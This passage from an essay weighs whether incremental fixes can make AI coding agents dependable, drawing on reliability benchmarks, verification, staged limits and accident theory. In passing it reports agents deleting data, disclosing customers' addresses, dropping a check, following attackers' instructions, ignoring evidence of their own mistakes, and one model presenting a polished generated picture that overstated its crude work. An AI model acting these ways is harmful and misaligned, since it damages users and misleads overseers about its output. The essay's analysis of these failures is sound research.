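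Programming is a difficult case for the first part of this argument, which assumes slow adoption. Robbes and colleagues found traces of coding agents in about three quarters of recently created projects, and Anthropic has already made agents act without asking first by default. The argument for resilience is stronger because it doesn't depend on slow adoption. Railway's off-site backups saved PocketOS's data after every earlier safeguard had failed, though recovery helps little when an agent discloses customers' addresses.

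The opposing case accepts most of this progress and denies that it will be enough. It rests on five premises of unequal strength.

### Average skill and consistency

One premise is that agents can become more capable on average without becoming much more dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) draws on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, and divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in all.

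| Dimension | Question | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Results; kinds of action; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Success with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; a score that combines them |
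| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks to which it assigns 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that assigns 70 percent confidence to every task and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose what to read.

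The measure for consistent results starts from the chance p that the agent succeeds at a given task. The variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when p is one half. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by this maximum and subtract it from 1:

consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / (1/4) = (2p − 1)²

The measure is 0.8², or 0.64, for p = 0.9 and 0.98², or 0.96, for p = 0.99. It is 0 when p = 0.5. It is 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails, because it ignores whether the result is good.

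An agent's score is the average of its scores on all tasks, so two agents that both succeed 90 percent of the time can score very differently. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores 0.64, while one that always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth scores 1. The owner can learn not to give the second agent the task it fails, but the first agent may fail at any task.

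Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had checked for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed the format of the data, made tools fail at random, and asked agents afterwards how confident they were.

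Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they could solve on another attempt, and the computing power they used varied widely. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because more capable models have more ways to do a task.

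The other dimensions improved unevenly. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many still did worse on reworded requests. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it worsened in some of the newest models. Recent models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, similar to the shop's mistaken credits. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average would make an agent look excellent even if it were harmless 99 percent of the time and catastrophic the other 1 percent.

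Defenders of incremental fixes can reply that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues answer that this is true only of a perfectly accurate agent, which nobody has, and that developers keep moving on to harder tasks. Their own formula supports the defenders more than this answer suggests. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10 to 90 percent, its consistency falls from 0.64 to zero and then returns to 0.64, so a large gain in skill can leave the score unchanged. If the success rate then reaches 99 percent, consistency rises to 0.96. A record that stayed flat over two years may partly show that success rates on many tasks were passing through the middle of the range.

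### Asking the same easy question sixteen times

Newer models have become much more consistent, at least on short questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its main score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, so one mistake in 16 answers fails the family.

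| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only 70 percent of the time. It does better because it repeatedly misses the same few questions.

The change between the two GPT versions counts against the premise. On a single question, GPT-6 Astra had a 98.0 percent chance of answering correctly at least once in four tries and a 94.9 percent chance of answering correctly all four times. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures were 97.9 and 97.5 percent. The newer version could solve no more questions than the older one, but it had almost stopped getting a question right on one try and wrong on another.

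This gain depended on letting the model reason at length. At the low-effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right 74.3 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra, though the margins of error overlap. An owner who upgraded but used the low-effort setting to save money might have gained nothing.

The exam is also a limited guide to programming. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, 73 percent of the wrong answers were mistakes about images, and agents had no tools to check their answers. People make mistakes on these questions too. Working alone, they got the original question of each family right only 90.8 percent of the time, and nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times in a row.

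The premise that consistency lags behind fits agents up to mid-2026 fairly well, but given the newest results, it is a poor basis for predicting that the lag will continue.

### More work and larger work

Another premise is that people will use better agents for more, which could cancel the gains. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes a year and 2 percent cause a failure, for a total of 20 failures. A better model cuts the rate tenfold to 0.2 percent, and the company responds by making twenty times as many changes. It now has

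20,000 × 0.002 = 40

failures a year. Each change is ten times safer, but the people who repair failures have twice as much to do.

Larger tasks can have the same effect. If an owner always gives the agent the largest tasks it can complete half the time, half will still fail however much the model improves. Each failure may also waste more work, such as a month's instead of an afternoon's.

However, use may not grow faster than reliability improves. If the chance of failure kept halving every four months, as it did between the two Claude releases, it would fall 64-fold in two years. The amount of code merged by Anthropic's engineers grew about eightfold over roughly the same length of time. If use grew at that rate, total failures would fall to an eighth of their current number. Two releases are weak evidence of a trend, and the growth figure comes from one company, but the calculation shows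 that the premise that use will grow faster needs evidence about both rates.

Owners might also accept twice as many failures for twenty times as much useful software, if the failures are mild. The premise is therefore strongest when the harm is irreversible or falls on people who did not share in the benefit. Because the premise concerns how people choose to use agents, limiting the number or size of changes could address it without a better model.

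### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Missing information is the clearest reason to expect that incremental fixes won't reduce errors below a certain level. Suppose 70 of every 100 shop owners who write "orders of €100 or more" mean the goods alone, and 30 mean the total including shipping. An agent that has only the request to go on and never asks will be wrong for at least 30 of them, however capable it is.

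The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against giving this premise too much weight. Clients do not write down everything that makes an animation or a floor plan professional, yet agents now meet the evaluators' standard far more often than they used to. Much of what people leave out is common knowledge that a model can learn. An agent might also work out which meaning the owner intended by reading the shop's published terms, or emails in which the owner complained about shipping costs.

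Progress may be slower here than in other areas. Redwood Research found that agents' judgement in less straightforward cases, including what makes code good, was improving much more slowly than their general ability to do tasks. It thinks such judgement depends mostly on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, where progress is perhaps two to three times slower than in AI overall.

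Human programmers also misread short requests, but they usually discover the mistake when they show the owner the result or ask a question. The floor therefore comes more from the rule against contact with the owner than from the use of AI, and the premise supports the strong form of the claim only for agents that never ask. Nobody has measured how many real requests depend on a fact that the agent could not have found for itself.

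### Rare failures and evidence that expires

Rare, severe failures are hard to measure before they happen. By the same formula as for staged releases, an owner needs about 300,000 changes without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 fail. At 160 changes a month, that would take 156 years. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation sets a far stricter target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

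The agent will not stay the same for that long, and Pan, Hong and Xie argue that reliability evidence applies only to the exact configuration that produced it. Frequent improvements therefore leave less time to gather evidence about each version, even as they make the agent better.

The tools used to measure progress can also become outdated. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on earlier models. It then rated GPT-5.5's work acceptable in 17.9 percent of projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to see the difference. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could show progress but not how much remained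 to be done.

Suppliers are better placed than a single shop. A company whose agents make millions of changes could observe 300,000 in a short time and learn from near misses, such as a deletion that a permission check blocked. But customers give agents different permissions and data, so a low average failure rate may hide a minority of dangerous deployments. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend that incident registries also record how much agents are used, which would be a useful incremental fix and take little work.

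This premise concerns what can be known about the risk and does not set a minimum for it. Agents could become safe enough before anybody could prove it. But an owner who has to decide today cannot tell whether agents are already safe enough or a severe failure just hasn't happened yet.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers adapt, so an agent's failure rate against last month's attacks may be a poor predictor of its failure rate against next month's. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measures, so an agent could score well on consistency and robustness and still follow an attacker's instructions. Consistency can help an attacker, because an attack that works once on a perfectly consistent agent will work every time.

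Defenders adapt as well. They can run the same models against their own software before release, and they choose which privileges an attacker could gain. If an attack costs €1,000 to develop and can obtain at most a €50 credit from a shop, few people will bother, even if it sometimes works. It may be worth developing if it can spread through a popular package that reaches thousands of agents. Attackers' adaptation is a good reason to expect the risk to persist, but the size of that risk depends on costs and incentives that incremental fixes can change.

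### What a proof can guarantee

A different approach is to require a guarantee that does not depend on the agent's success rate. In formal verification, someone states a required property mathematically, and the agent supplies the program with a proof that it has that property. A separate program, the proof checker, checks every logical step. Its result does not depend on how persuasively the agent describes its work to the owner.

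For the shop, the property might be that for every possible order o,

discount(o) > 0 ⇒ goods(o) ≥ 100

In words, any order that gets a discount contains at least €100 of goods. The agent's original test checked only one €200 basket, whereas a proof covers every basket, including one with €97 of goods and €5 of shipping. If the system also rejects any later change that lacks a valid proof, the property holds as reliably after a thousand changes as after one, so p in the p^N formula is effectively 1 for this property.

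CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, shows that guarantees based on proofs can hold in practice. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and other C compilers on random programs. They found hundreds of bugs across the compilers, but the few in CompCert were all in parts without proofs.

Proofs used to take specialists years, which kept them out of ordinary software, but AI has begun to change this. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving; 44 percent in Verus, a tool for Rust; and 27 percent in Lean, where the proof writer has to supply more of the steps. Those results are more than a year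 old, and Anthropic now reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and its twin, Mythos 5.2, wrote out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in checkable form in 30 hours.

The difficulty is moving from the proof to the specification. Fermat's theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agree on what the line means. The shop's owner might just as easily have approved this property:

discount(o) > 0 ⇒ goods(o) + shipping(o) ≥ 100

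The agent's original mistaken code satisfies this formula, so the checker would accept the proof. A specification can also be too weak. A program that never gives anyone a discount satisfies both formulas, so the owner needs another property specifying who must receive one. If the agent writes the specification itself, the formula will contain the same misreading as the code.

A proof also covers only what the specification describes. It can establish that a script credits each eligible customer once, but not that the script is connected to the right database or that the outside payment service behaves as documented. Proofs suit properties that are stable and easy to state, such as "no order has a negative quantity". Requiring a proof of that property would have kept the check that the faster checkout dropped. Proofs help much less in judging whether a page is confusing. A short list of proved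 properties still gives the owner far less to review than the code does.

### Limits on what agents may decide

Owners can also reserve some decisions for people, however good the agents become. The shop's agent might be allowed to change how prices appear on the page but not who qualifies for a discount, and to prepare credits but not issue them. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior operator's, while giving it no more authority than an untrusted program.

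Rabanser and colleagues would base the limits on measured reliability, requiring an agent to reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves from a trial to live work. They point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its output. Such thresholds would allow agents more autonomy as they improve, but reliability would have to be measured again after every change of model.

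The main objection is that a change made for one decision can also affect others, as the faster checkout showed. A fixed limit enforced outside the agent, such as a database rule against negative quantities, would catch that case, but only if somebody had thought to add it.

### Tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, no matter how good any single component is. In an interactively complex system, small failures in separate parts combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly triggers the next and leaves no time to intervene. Perrow considered universities complex but loosely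 coupled, so trouble in one department rarely spreads to another. He also warned that extra safety devices can add complexity.

The PocketOS incident fits his description, because several faults that were each survivable alone combined within seconds. A better model would cause fewer small failures, but it would not remove the connections between the parts, and it might add connections faster because it would add features faster.

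Perrow's theory supports the strong form of the claim, but it also suggests which incremental fixes to prefer. Railway's 48-hour delay before deletion and a staged release both loosen the coupling by giving people time to react, while another automatic reviewer that approves changes within seconds does not. The theory is hard to test because it gives no accident rate, and its supporters can attribute any long safe record to luck.

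The best-known reply comes from research on high-reliability organisations. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power stations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. They found that these organisations trained continually, had several people watch the same operation, and tended to let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. On a carrier's flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor who sees a danger must stop operations without asking a superior. Crews also turn over quickly, so a carrier's safety does not depend on every member having years of experience.

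The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected it to support the high-reliability researchers, since there had been no accidental nuclear war. Instead he found many near misses, some involving the safety systems themselves, and organisations that had played down their mistakes and learned little from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

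Teams of agents could copy some of the carriers' habits, such as overlapping checks and a power to halt any release. Others would be harder to copy. A sailor's duty to stop operations works because the sailor recognises danger, but in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, agents had evidence of the mistake and did not act on it. The organisations in this research also kept many trained people close to the equipment at all times, so their success is better evidence for close human involvement than for letting software change without it.
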